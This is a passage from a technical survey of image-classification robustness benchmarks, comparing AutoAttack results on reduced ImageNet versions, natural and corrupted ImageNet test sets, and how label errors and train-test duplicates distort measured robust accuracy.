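| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

In AdvXL's comparison, which uses the RobustBench images, the Swin-L scores 59.6% and the ConvNeXt-L scores 58.5%. Both models also have higher clean accuracy on the random sample, so its images are probably a little easier. The two models rank in the same order on both sets of images, but the random sample raises one model's score by 2.7 points, more than many papers claim as an improvement. A random sample of 1,000 images also leaves about 360 of the 1,000 classes without an image.

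In papers on attack transfer, researchers make an attacked image with one model and try it on another. They often use 1,000 images from a contest held at the 2017 NIPS conference. These have ImageNet labels, but the organisers collected them separately from the validation set. The set is small, easy to download and familiar, so researchers can compare a new attack with many earlier ones. The scores are less useful for judging defences, because a transferred attack doesn't use the gradients of the model under test and so usually finds fewer errors than AutoAttack would. Some papers also still use the contest's largest budget, 16/255.

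Transfer papers also tend to report a success rate, often only for images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. To convert such a rate s into robust accuracy, one needs the clean accuracy a:

robust accuracy = a × (1 − s)

If a model classifies 80% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 48%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would wrongly give 60%.

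The alternative is to test every validation image with an attack that takes less compute, as *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* did with 40-step PGD. This nearly removes the sampling error but makes it more likely that the measured robust accuracy is too high. AutoAttack isn't exhaustive on ImageNet either. Its targeted attacks normally try nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. These are the wrong classes the model scores highest, so trying the rest would probably lower the measured accuracy only slightly.

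### The reduced versions

The reduced versions save computation by shrinking the pictures, dropping classes or both:

| Version | Classes | Training images | Images for testing | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | Varies; usually 224 × 224 after cropping |
| ImageNet 64 × 64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 |
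| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 (500 per class) | 10,000 (validation; test labels withheld) | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | About 128,000 | 5,000 | Usually 224 × 224 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 | Varies; smaller copies available |
| Restricted ImageNet | 9, merged from 203 | About 258,000 | 10,150 | Usually 224 × 224 |

The 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet keep every class and image, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of resolution from that of class count. One pass through the 32 × 32 training set takes about 26 times as much computation as a pass through CIFAR-10, but only 1/49 as much as a pass through full-size ImageNet.

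ImageNet-100 keeps ImageNet's large pictures but only 100 of its 1,000 classes, and researchers have used different lists of 100. A random list would contain about 12 breeds of dog, while the first 100 classes in the usual order are all animals but include no dogs. Scores on two lists could differ by several points even for the same training method, so a paper needs to publish its list.

Imagenette's ten classes, which include church, golf ball and tench (a fish), are easy to tell apart, so an attacker has no similar class to aim for. *S2O* reports gains under AutoAttack on Imagenette of 2.2 points for a ViT-B and 3.4 points for a DeiT-S, a smaller transformer. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

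Pre-training on ImageNet-1k includes most of Imagenette's current test images, with their labels. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, or 500 for Imagenette's ten classes, but the current version of Imagenette has 3,925 test images, so at least 3,425 of them must come from ImageNet's training set. The comparison in *S2O* may still be fair, because both versions of each network had this advantage, but the scores don't measure robustness on new images. An earlier version of Imagenette avoids the problem by using only the 500 validation images for testing.

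### How merging classes raises the score

Restricted ImageNet merges 203 of the contest classes into nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. As with CIFAR-100's coarse labels, confusing two classes in the same group no longer lowers the score.

Suppose a model classifies 100 dog photographs by breed under attack. It gets 30 right, names the wrong breed for 60 and names another animal for 10. Its robust accuracy is 30% with the original labels and 90% if all the breeds are merged into one "dog" label. A new attack aimed at the merged labels would lower the 90%, perhaps by a lot, as Ma and colleagues found when they merged CIFAR-100's labels.

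Restricted ImageNet's merged classes are very uneven. All 118 dog breeds become one class, with 5,900 of the 10,150 validation images, so a classifier that always outputs "dog" scores 58.1% at any perturbation budget. A robust accuracy of 60% would be excellent for most ImageNet models but is almost worthless on Restricted ImageNet, unless the researchers balance the classes. Its usual budget of 0.005 is about a third of the ImageNet budget. Restricted ImageNet passes Yang and colleagues' test of class separation at that budget, but many easy tasks would too.

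Merging classes makes sense if the user only cares about the broad category. For example, a camera that counts birds doesn't need to distinguish robins from jays.

### Tiny ImageNet

A pass through Tiny ImageNet's training set takes about eight times as much computation as one through a CIFAR set, and about 1/157 as much as one through full-size ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, with the same number of training images per class.

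Robust accuracies on it vary widely. In the table below, the PreActResNet-18 results are from *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), which proposes a training loss called QUB. The transformer results are from *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023), whose method is called ADML.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
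|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Undefended | 63.27% | 0.00% |
| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 46.70% | 16.33% |
| PreActResNet-18 | N-FGSM | 44.96% | 16.70% |
| PreActResNet-18 | FGSM-PGI with QUB | 43.32% | 18.03% |
| ViT-S/16 | PGD | 73.8% | 31.8% |
| ViT-S/16 | ADML | 75.6% | 42.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | TRADES | 73.2% | 39.4% |

Under attack, the transformers score about twice as high as the PreActResNet-18 or more. Most of this difference probably comes from pretraining on ImageNet. The PGD-trained ViT-S/16 has a clean accuracy of 73.8% on Tiny ImageNet but only 59.9% on CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes. A network trained only on Tiny ImageNet's 500 images per class would be unlikely to do so much better on the task with more classes. The ViT-S/16 also beats the undefended PreActResNet-18 on clean images by more than 10 percentage points.

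Pre-training on ImageNet may also expose a network to Tiny ImageNet's test images. Tiny ImageNet holds out 100 images per class for validation and testing, but ImageNet has only 50 public validation images per class, so some of the held-out images probably come from ImageNet's training set. Researchers should check for duplicates before using a pre-trained network, or train from scratch.

Another difficulty is that RobustBench sets no perturbation budget for Tiny ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* trains and attacks at 8/255, as on the CIFAR sets. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets its budget to a twentieth of the length of a "signal" vector from its mathematical model of the data. That suits its theory, but its robust accuracies can't be compared directly with scores at 8/255. The paper also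 starts from a ViT-B pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection.

Reported robustness also depends on the attack. TRADES scores 21.76% under ten-step PGD and 16.33% under AutoAttack, so a method tested only with PGD could seem about 5 points better than an equally robust one tested with AutoAttack. Small leads are doubtful even under the same attack. At a robust accuracy near 17%, the standard error on 10,000 images is about 0.4 points, as large as N-FGSM's lead over TRADES.

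The training times are more useful to compare. N-FGSM took 2.66 hours and TRADES took 16.55, yet they reached nearly the same robustness and only slightly different clean accuracy. Someone with limited computing time could run N-FGSM six times with different random starts in the time one TRADES run takes.

Certified accuracies are measured at much smaller budgets. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues certified about 26% of Tiny ImageNet's validation images at 1/255, with a clean accuracy near 39%. That percentage is higher than most of the PreActResNet-18 scores above, but the two kinds of result can't be ranked against each other because the attacker here has only an eighth of the usual 8/255 budget. Certifying images at 1/255 is still a much harder test for a proof method on Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes than on MNIST.

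### Do rankings carry over to full ImageNet?

Large differences between kinds of training seem to carry over from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet. *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 229 models, and its datasets include Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-50, a 50-class selection. On every dataset, models trained to withstand random noise had almost no robustness to deliberate attacks, while adversarially trained models had some.

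For robustness to random noise, the ranking depends on how one counts. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn evenly from the permitted range:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Answers kept, noise 0.03 | Answers kept, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

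The last two columns cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all images it gets right. At a noise level of 0.03, or about 8/255, that share is 92.6% for the undefended model and 83.5% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.12, the undefended model falls to 44.6% and the PGD-trained one to 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training against random noise may have little practical use. But for a user who expects only mild noise, the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training would outweigh the benefit.

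Rankings of network designs are less reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues compared ViT with ConvNeXt on ImageNet under 20-step PGD, using the same training recipe for both:

| Training data | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, base-size networks | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet-1k and 400 million web images, large networks | 62.2% | 58.5% |

ConvNeXt leads in the smaller experiment and trails in the larger one, although the test pictures are the same. A reduced dataset changes the amount of training data and usually the size of the network, so a researcher using one could easily pick the wrong design. Some designs can't run on reduced datasets unchanged. Swin compares patches within windows of 7 × 7 patches, but a 112 × 112 picture leaves only a 3 × 3 grid by the network's last stage, and a 64 × 64 picture would leave an even smaller one.

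The gain from a training method also depends on the network and the dataset. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, the same method raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 5.8 points for a ViT-B and 0.7 for a Swin-B. With ADML, a ViT-S/16 gained 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.2 on CIFAR-100 and 10.8 on Tiny ImageNet. Someone who had seen only the CIFAR results would not have predicted the gain on Tiny ImageNet, and using that gain to predict one on full ImageNet would be just as risky.

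The best way to test whether Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet rank defences in the same order would be to train the same 20 or so defences from scratch on both, attack them all with AutoAttack, and compare the rankings. The ImageNet half would take a lot of compute, even with short training. Until someone does this, Tiny ImageNet is best used to weed out methods that fail badly, and a lead of one or two points on it still needs to be confirmed on ImageNet.

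## ImageNet test sets made of natural, redrawn and corrupted images

Several test sets with ImageNet in their name test whether a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k stays accurate when the source, style or quality of its images changes. Their makers collected new photographs or drawings, or blurred and darkened existing images. These sets involve no attacker, and every model is tested on the same images, so a score is ordinary accuracy.

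Papers don't always distinguish between the two kinds of test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports an "attack success rate" on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On those sets, this rate is the proportion of a model's accuracy lost when the images change.

| Test set | Classes | Images | Colour | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
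| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Colour | New photographs, collected by the original method |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 7,500 | Colour | Photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong |
| ImageNet-O | None of the 1,000 | 2,000 | Colour | Objects the model has no label for |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | Mixed | Paintings, toys, tattoos, line drawings |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,000 | Black and white | Sketches |
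| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 3.75 million (50,000 × 75) | Colour | 15 corruptions at five strengths |
| ObjectNet | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet-1k | 50,000 | Colour | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 750,000 (10,000 × 75) | Colour | 15 corruptions at five strengths |
| MNIST-C | 10 | 150,000 (10,000 × 15) | Greyscale | 15 corruptions at one strength |

The images in ImageNet-O show objects that belong to none of the classes a model can choose from. The score measures how well the model separates these unfamiliar objects from familiar ones by being less confident about them. Guessing scores 16.7%, because the test mixes 2,000 unfamiliar images with 10,000 ordinary ones. A ResNet-50 scores 16.2%.

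### New photographs

To make ImageNet-V2, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection. They took photographs from Flickr with similar upload dates and gave online workers the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models kept almost the same order:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

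A model that scores 80% on the original ImageNet images would score about 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate photographs, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found a statistical bias in the selection and estimated the true drop at 3.6 percentage points. ImageNet-V2 is therefore a mild test, and much of the drop may come from how Recht and colleagues picked the images.

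ObjectNet is a harder test set, made of photographs that workers took of objects in their own homes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues gave the workers random instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera position. On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, although the objects were mostly centred and unobstructed.

### How ImageNet-A depends on ResNet-50

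Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. These aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since nobody changed a pixel. The selection had four steps:

1. Download many labelled pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. Delete the picture if either network gets any crop right, or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
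3. Keep at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
4. Pick clear pictures of a single class by hand.

Of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures downloaded, 8,925 remained after the network filter, 1,452 after the limit on confusions and 80 (about one in a thousand) after the selection by hand.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A, whereas typical classifiers score at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Its score is low mostly because the filter kept pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so ranking ResNet-50 against other designs on this set would be unfair. But other networks also do badly. A DenseNet-121 scores about 2% and a DeiT-base transformer 28.2%, while Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at roughly 90%. Many of the pictures therefore reveal weaknesses that networks share, such as relying on the background.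 A filter based on a transformer would presumably have kept different pictures, which would have been hardest for transformers.

### ImageNet-C and its error formula

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 corruptions by program:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
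- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the error rates of f at the five strengths of c, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages CE over the 15 corruptions, and papers give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means that it makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet, on average over the corruptions, not that it gets 76.7% of images wrong.

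A second measure, relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Suppose a model has a 24% error on clean images and averages 60% under fog, while AlexNet has 44% and 80%. The model's CE for fog is 60/80, or 75%. Its relative CE is (60 − 24)/(80 − 44), or 100%, because fog raises both networks' error by 36 points. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

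Published figures aren't always comparable. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports plain accuracy at the highest strength only, which will look much worse than an average over all five strengths. Some papers count 19 corruptions instead of the usual 15, because Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra for each of the four groups, for use in development. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) gives the number as 19 but lists only the usual 15. The choice of corruptions matters too. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has seven kinds of noise and blur but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects.

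### 200 possible answers or 1,000

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover 200 classes each, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier computes scores for 1,000. The tester can accept the highest of all 1,000 scores or ignore the 800 classes that aren't in the set. If a model shown a dragonfly scores one of those 800 classes highest and "dragonfly" second, its answer is wrong when all 1,000 classes are allowed but right when the 800 are ignored. Ignoring them can never make a correct answer wrong, so accuracy with 200 classes is always at least as high.

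Error on ImageNet-R should be compared with error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 has an error of 7.9% on those photographs and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, so the change of style adds 56 points. Subtracting the model's 23.9% error on all of ImageNet-1k would give 40 points, which understates the effect because the 200 classes are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000.

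Models that match pictures to text raise the same problem, because the tester writes the list of possible answers. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which adversarially trains such models, also words the answers differently for each test set. On ImageNet-Sketch, each answer is "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name. This wording gives the model information about the image style that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. A paper should state the number of answers and their wording.

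### What sketches show about colour and texture

Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, 2019) made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and each class name, limited to black-and-white results. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand. Where fewer than 50 were left in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies, so not all of the set's 50,000 images are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues reused these drawings in ImageNet-R but left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

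AlexNet scores 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 56.5% on ImageNet. Sketches have no colour and little natural texture, such as fur or wood grain, so the drop fits the idea that networks depend on both. AlexNet labelled one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop.

But the drop can't be attributed to colour and texture alone, because a sketch also simplifies the object's shape, exaggerates some parts and usually omits the background. Converting the same photographs to grey tests the effect of colour more directly. When Wang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 92% to 87.7%. Inverting the colours lowered it much further, to 62.8%.

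In *The Shape of Events*, turning the test photographs grey reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy 37% as much as switching to ImageNet-Sketch did, so missing colour probably explains only about that share of the Sketch drop. The rest must come from texture, shape, background and the choice of pictures.

### Does robustness to attacks carry over?

Bai, Luo and Zhao (2020), in *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cite an argument by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that robustness to attacks and to corruptions are two forms of the same thing. Random noise is the easiest case to work through. Suppose the boundary of an image's class is flat and lies at an L2 distance r. If every pixel value gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the image crosses the boundary with probability

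Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has r = 2.33 × 0.1, or 0.233. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise itself has an L2 norm of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. An attacker can therefore succeed with a change about 170 times smaller than noise the model nearly always withstands. Moving the boundary further away helps against both, but good results under noise are weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

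The argument doesn't cover fog or a change of style, which alter an image in large, organised ways. There, adversarial training often hurts:

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.17% | 1.68% |

The MNIST-C figures come from Mu and Gilmer (2019), whose printed averages of 91.21% and 80.06% include the clean digits, which the table leaves out. The two networks also differ in design, but the results for individual corruptions fit the explanation that L∞ training on MNIST teaches a network to round pixels at about 0.5. Brightening the image lifts the blank background towards or past that threshold, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 44.64%, compared with 97.32% for the ordinary one. Fog and impulse noise also hurt the adversarially trained network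 much more than the ordinary one. It did better than the ordinary network when the digits were reduced to their edges, with 79.76% against 67.17%.

On ImageNet-R, adversarial training at 4/255 narrowed the accuracy gap between ordinary photographs and renditions from 56.0 points to 43.5. The gap shrank because accuracy fell on both, but by more on ordinary photographs, where it dropped 17 points. The ImageNet-A figures are not very informative, because both are close to zero by design.

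Results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable. Croce and colleagues tested the models in the RobustBench library, which then held 39 trained against L∞ attacks and 17 against L2 attacks, on CIFAR-10-C and two sets of new photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three, and the L2 models improved most clearly on CIFAR-10-C. Part of this correlation probably comes from clean accuracy, which also tends to be higher in the more robust models. Averaging over corruptions can also hide large drops in accuracy, such as those of L∞ models in heavy fog. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the shifted images, models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were usually more robust on those images too.

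RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corruptions, which listed 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 ImageNet models in 2021. It averages accuracy over corruption types and strengths and uses no attack, so "robust accuracy on RobustBench" can mean accuracy either under adversarial attack or on corrupted images.

A defence that fails against attackers can still help against ordinary changes to an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, which stronger attacks had broken, made a model's predictions much more stable on ImageNet-P, a set of image sequences with small changes from frame to frame.

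More recent results also show limited transfer. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tested a new adversarial training method on CIFAR-10-C, where it beat ordinary adversarial training by only 0.57 points. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns, and the networks handled new pattern shapes but not new colours. Mu and Gilmer had earlier found limited transfer among 31 corruptions of MNIST. Training on all but one raised average accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

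Anyone who needs a classifier to withstand both attackers and bad weather therefore has to test for both and check the results for each corruption separately.

### Where large models stand

Large models do much better on most of these sets than earlier models did. *DINOv3* (2025) gives results for a network with 7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled images, with only a final linear layer trained on ImageNet-1k.

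| Test set | Older network | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.0% (ResNet-152) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% (ResNet-50) | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | 76.7 (ResNet-50) | 19.6 |
| ObjectNet | 40–45 points below ImageNet | 79.0% |

DINOv3 has 88.4% accuracy on the ordinary validation images. From that figure, the formula of Recht and colleagues predicts 77.9% on ImageNet-V2, but DINOv3 scores 3.5 points higher than this older trend. Its ImageNet-A score is close to the human estimate. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports better results than DINOv3's on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. These figures don't measure how well the models would do under AutoAttack.

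Model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data. Across 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that the success rate, averaged over six kinds of image change, was 3.2 points lower with ten times as many training images and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so these two figures overlap. The type of data matters too. The study's formula predicts a rate of about 30% for the roughly 142 million selected images used to train DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, but the largest DINOv2 model had a rate of 10.3%, the lowest of all 36.

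### Test images in the training data

High scores may partly reflect what the models saw in training. A training set may contain the test pictures themselves, or so many similar ones that their style is no longer unfamiliar to the model.

Most of ImageNet-R's pictures come from Flickr, so a large collection of web images could easily include some of them. ImageNet-R also tests a change of style only for models trained on photographs. ImageNet's makers told workers to reject paintings and drawings, and pre-training on the full ImageNet collection lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. Pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures can help, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that Instagram contains renditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adds that it is unclear how many renditions are in the Instagram data or in JFT-300M,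 a large private collection.

The images in ImageNet-Sketch came from a public image search, so it has the same weakness. ImageNet-O is worse, because all its images come from the full ImageNet collection, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on that collection. The corrupted images in ImageNet-C are less likely to appear in a web collection, but the clean validation photographs they were made from may well appear in one.

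Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone can search a training set for copies, and their terms forbid training on the images. Testers need to remove the border before running a model, or the model will classify a slightly altered picture.

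## Checking the data for faults before testing

Few datasets have a marker like ObjectNet's red border, so testers have to look for most faults themselves. It makes sense to check the dataset's description first, which takes a minute, and the choice of test images last, which may require a trial attack.

### Errors in the description

Papers on adversarial attacks sometimes get basic facts about their datasets wrong. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, describe SVHN's images as "classified into 1000 classes". SVHN has ten classes, one for each digit, according to its makers' description, reproduced by Academic Torrents (2011). The mistake changes how readers would interpret the results. The paper's attack, which warps the image, cut one network's accuracy on SVHN to 9.19%. That is slightly below the 10% expected from guessing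 among ten classes, but it would be about 92 times the rate expected with 1,000. Naderi and colleagues also swap the test sets of SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, attributing SVHN's 26,032 images to Fashion-MNIST.

Both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, as Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, but Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) state in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* that "CIFAR10 is a subset of the ImageNet data set". A reader who believed this would wrongly suspect that every network pre-trained on ImageNet had seen the CIFAR-10 test images.

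The same paper has a more serious problem with its MNIST budget. Schwinn and colleagues use 8/255 but cite Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3. At 8/255, even an undefended MNIST network can look robust. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) measured 94.22% accuracy for one under FGSM at that budget, and 98.98% on clean digits.

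MNIST digits are 28 × 28 pixels and contain grey levels, according to LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database*. Wang, Gao and Qi describe a digit as a "32x32 pixel black and white image", and Pan and Zufelt give the same size for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Pan and Zufelt evidently used the right files, since their half-size images are 14 × 14. The wrong size would raise the input dimension from 784 to 1,024, and the largest L2 change at an L∞ budget of 0.3 from 8.4 to 9.6. Some researchers pad the digits to 32 × 32 to fit a network. This adds 240 border pixels that an attacker can change, so a paper should report the padding.

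To check for faults, one can load the files and print the image size, the lowest and highest pixel values, and the number of images with each label. This also reveals unexpected label codes. SVHN's original files label the digit 0 as 10, while many programs expect 0. If a model trained with labels 0 to 9 is scored against the original test labels, all 1,744 images of the digit 0 count as errors, and accuracy can fall by 6.7 points before any attack.

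### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used classifiers to find images whose labels looked doubtful. Five online workers then examined each flagged image, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate | Score of a model that always names the true class |
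|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 99.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 99.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 94.15% |
| ImageNet-1k (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 94.17% |

The workers saw only flagged images, so the true error rates are probably higher. Experts also reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had not flagged and found faults in 16.0% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that ImageNet's total error rate is closer to 20%.

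That 20% includes several kinds of fault. Weighting the experts' results by the numbers of flagged and unflagged images gives these rough shares of the validation set:

- 5% clearly belong to a different class.
- 4% match neither the given label nor the classifier's suggestion.
- 10% match both.

About half of the "errors" are therefore pictures with two correct answers. An untargeted attack can succeed on such a picture by moving the model from one correct answer to the other. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues published new validation labels that allow several classes for one picture. Researchers who use these labels in a robustness test have to rerun the attack and aim for any class outside the allowed ones. Rescoring old attacked images would overstate the model's robustness, as merging classes after an attack does.

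The effect of wrong labels on robust accuracy follows from a simple formula:

measured robust accuracy = (1 − e) × R + e × q

- e is the share of wrong labels.
- R is the model's robust accuracy on correctly labelled images.
- q is the share of wrongly labelled images on which the model still gives the wrong label under attack.

A model that always names the true class has R = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If q is 0 for today's best models too, the confirmed error rates imply these values of R:

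- CIFAR-10: 73.71 / 0.9946 = 74.1%
- CIFAR-100: 42.66 / 0.9415 = 45.3%
- ImageNet: 71.0 / 0.9417 = 75.4%

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels matter much less than images that the attack makes unrecognisable. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, however, wrong labels can make a model's measured robustness several points lower than its real robustness.

A model can also exceed the limit by reproducing the labelling mistakes. Bunzel's averages imply a clean accuracy of about 96.1% for the best undefended CIFAR-100 model, which is 1.9 points above the 94.15% limit in the table. That model must therefore give the original label on at least a third of the images with confirmed errors.

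Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the 34 ImageNet models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But on just the images with a clear correction, the top model, NASNet, fell to 29th and the lowest-ranked, ResNet-18, rose to first. How the images were chosen may explain part of this reversal, because a ResNet-50 had flagged them and suggested the new labels. These were ordinary models tested on clean images, so it is unclear whether robust models would behave the same way.

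ImageNet also has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and two named "maillot". A model that matches pictures to class names can't separate two classes with the same name. If it always picks the first of each pair, it misclassifies up to 100 of the 50,000 validation images, which lowers its accuracy by up to 0.2 percentage points. Longer names let the model distinguish the two crane classes.

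### Duplicates in the training and test sets

A model can classify a test image from memory if the training set contains a copy. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for copies in the CIFAR sets. They trained a small network and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One person inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The duplicates included exact copies, differently processed versions of one photograph, and photographs that were hard to tell apart.

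Barz and Denzler found training-set duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%). Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% also include duplicates within the test sets. Recht and colleagues had put the CIFAR-10 share at 8%, so the figure probably depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates. Some classes have far more duplicates than others. Barz and Denzler list 33 for cockroaches, a CIFAR-100 class with 100 test images.

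A ResNet-110 had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs, the average error rate of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks stayed the same except that two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

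Those results are for clean accuracy. Duplicates could raise robust accuracy by more, because adversarially trained networks overfit so badly. If a share s of the test images have duplicates, and robust accuracy is T on those and R on the rest, the duplicates add

s × (T − R)

Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. If it also reached 93% on the 2.86% of test images that duplicate training images, its accuracy on the rest would be about 42%, and the duplicates would raise its test score by 0.0286 × (93 − 42), or 1.5 points. For a CIFAR-100 network with the same robust accuracy on training images and 25% on test images, duplicates would add between 6 and 7 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since most duplicates are not exact copies, and early stopping and synthetic images reduce memorisation.

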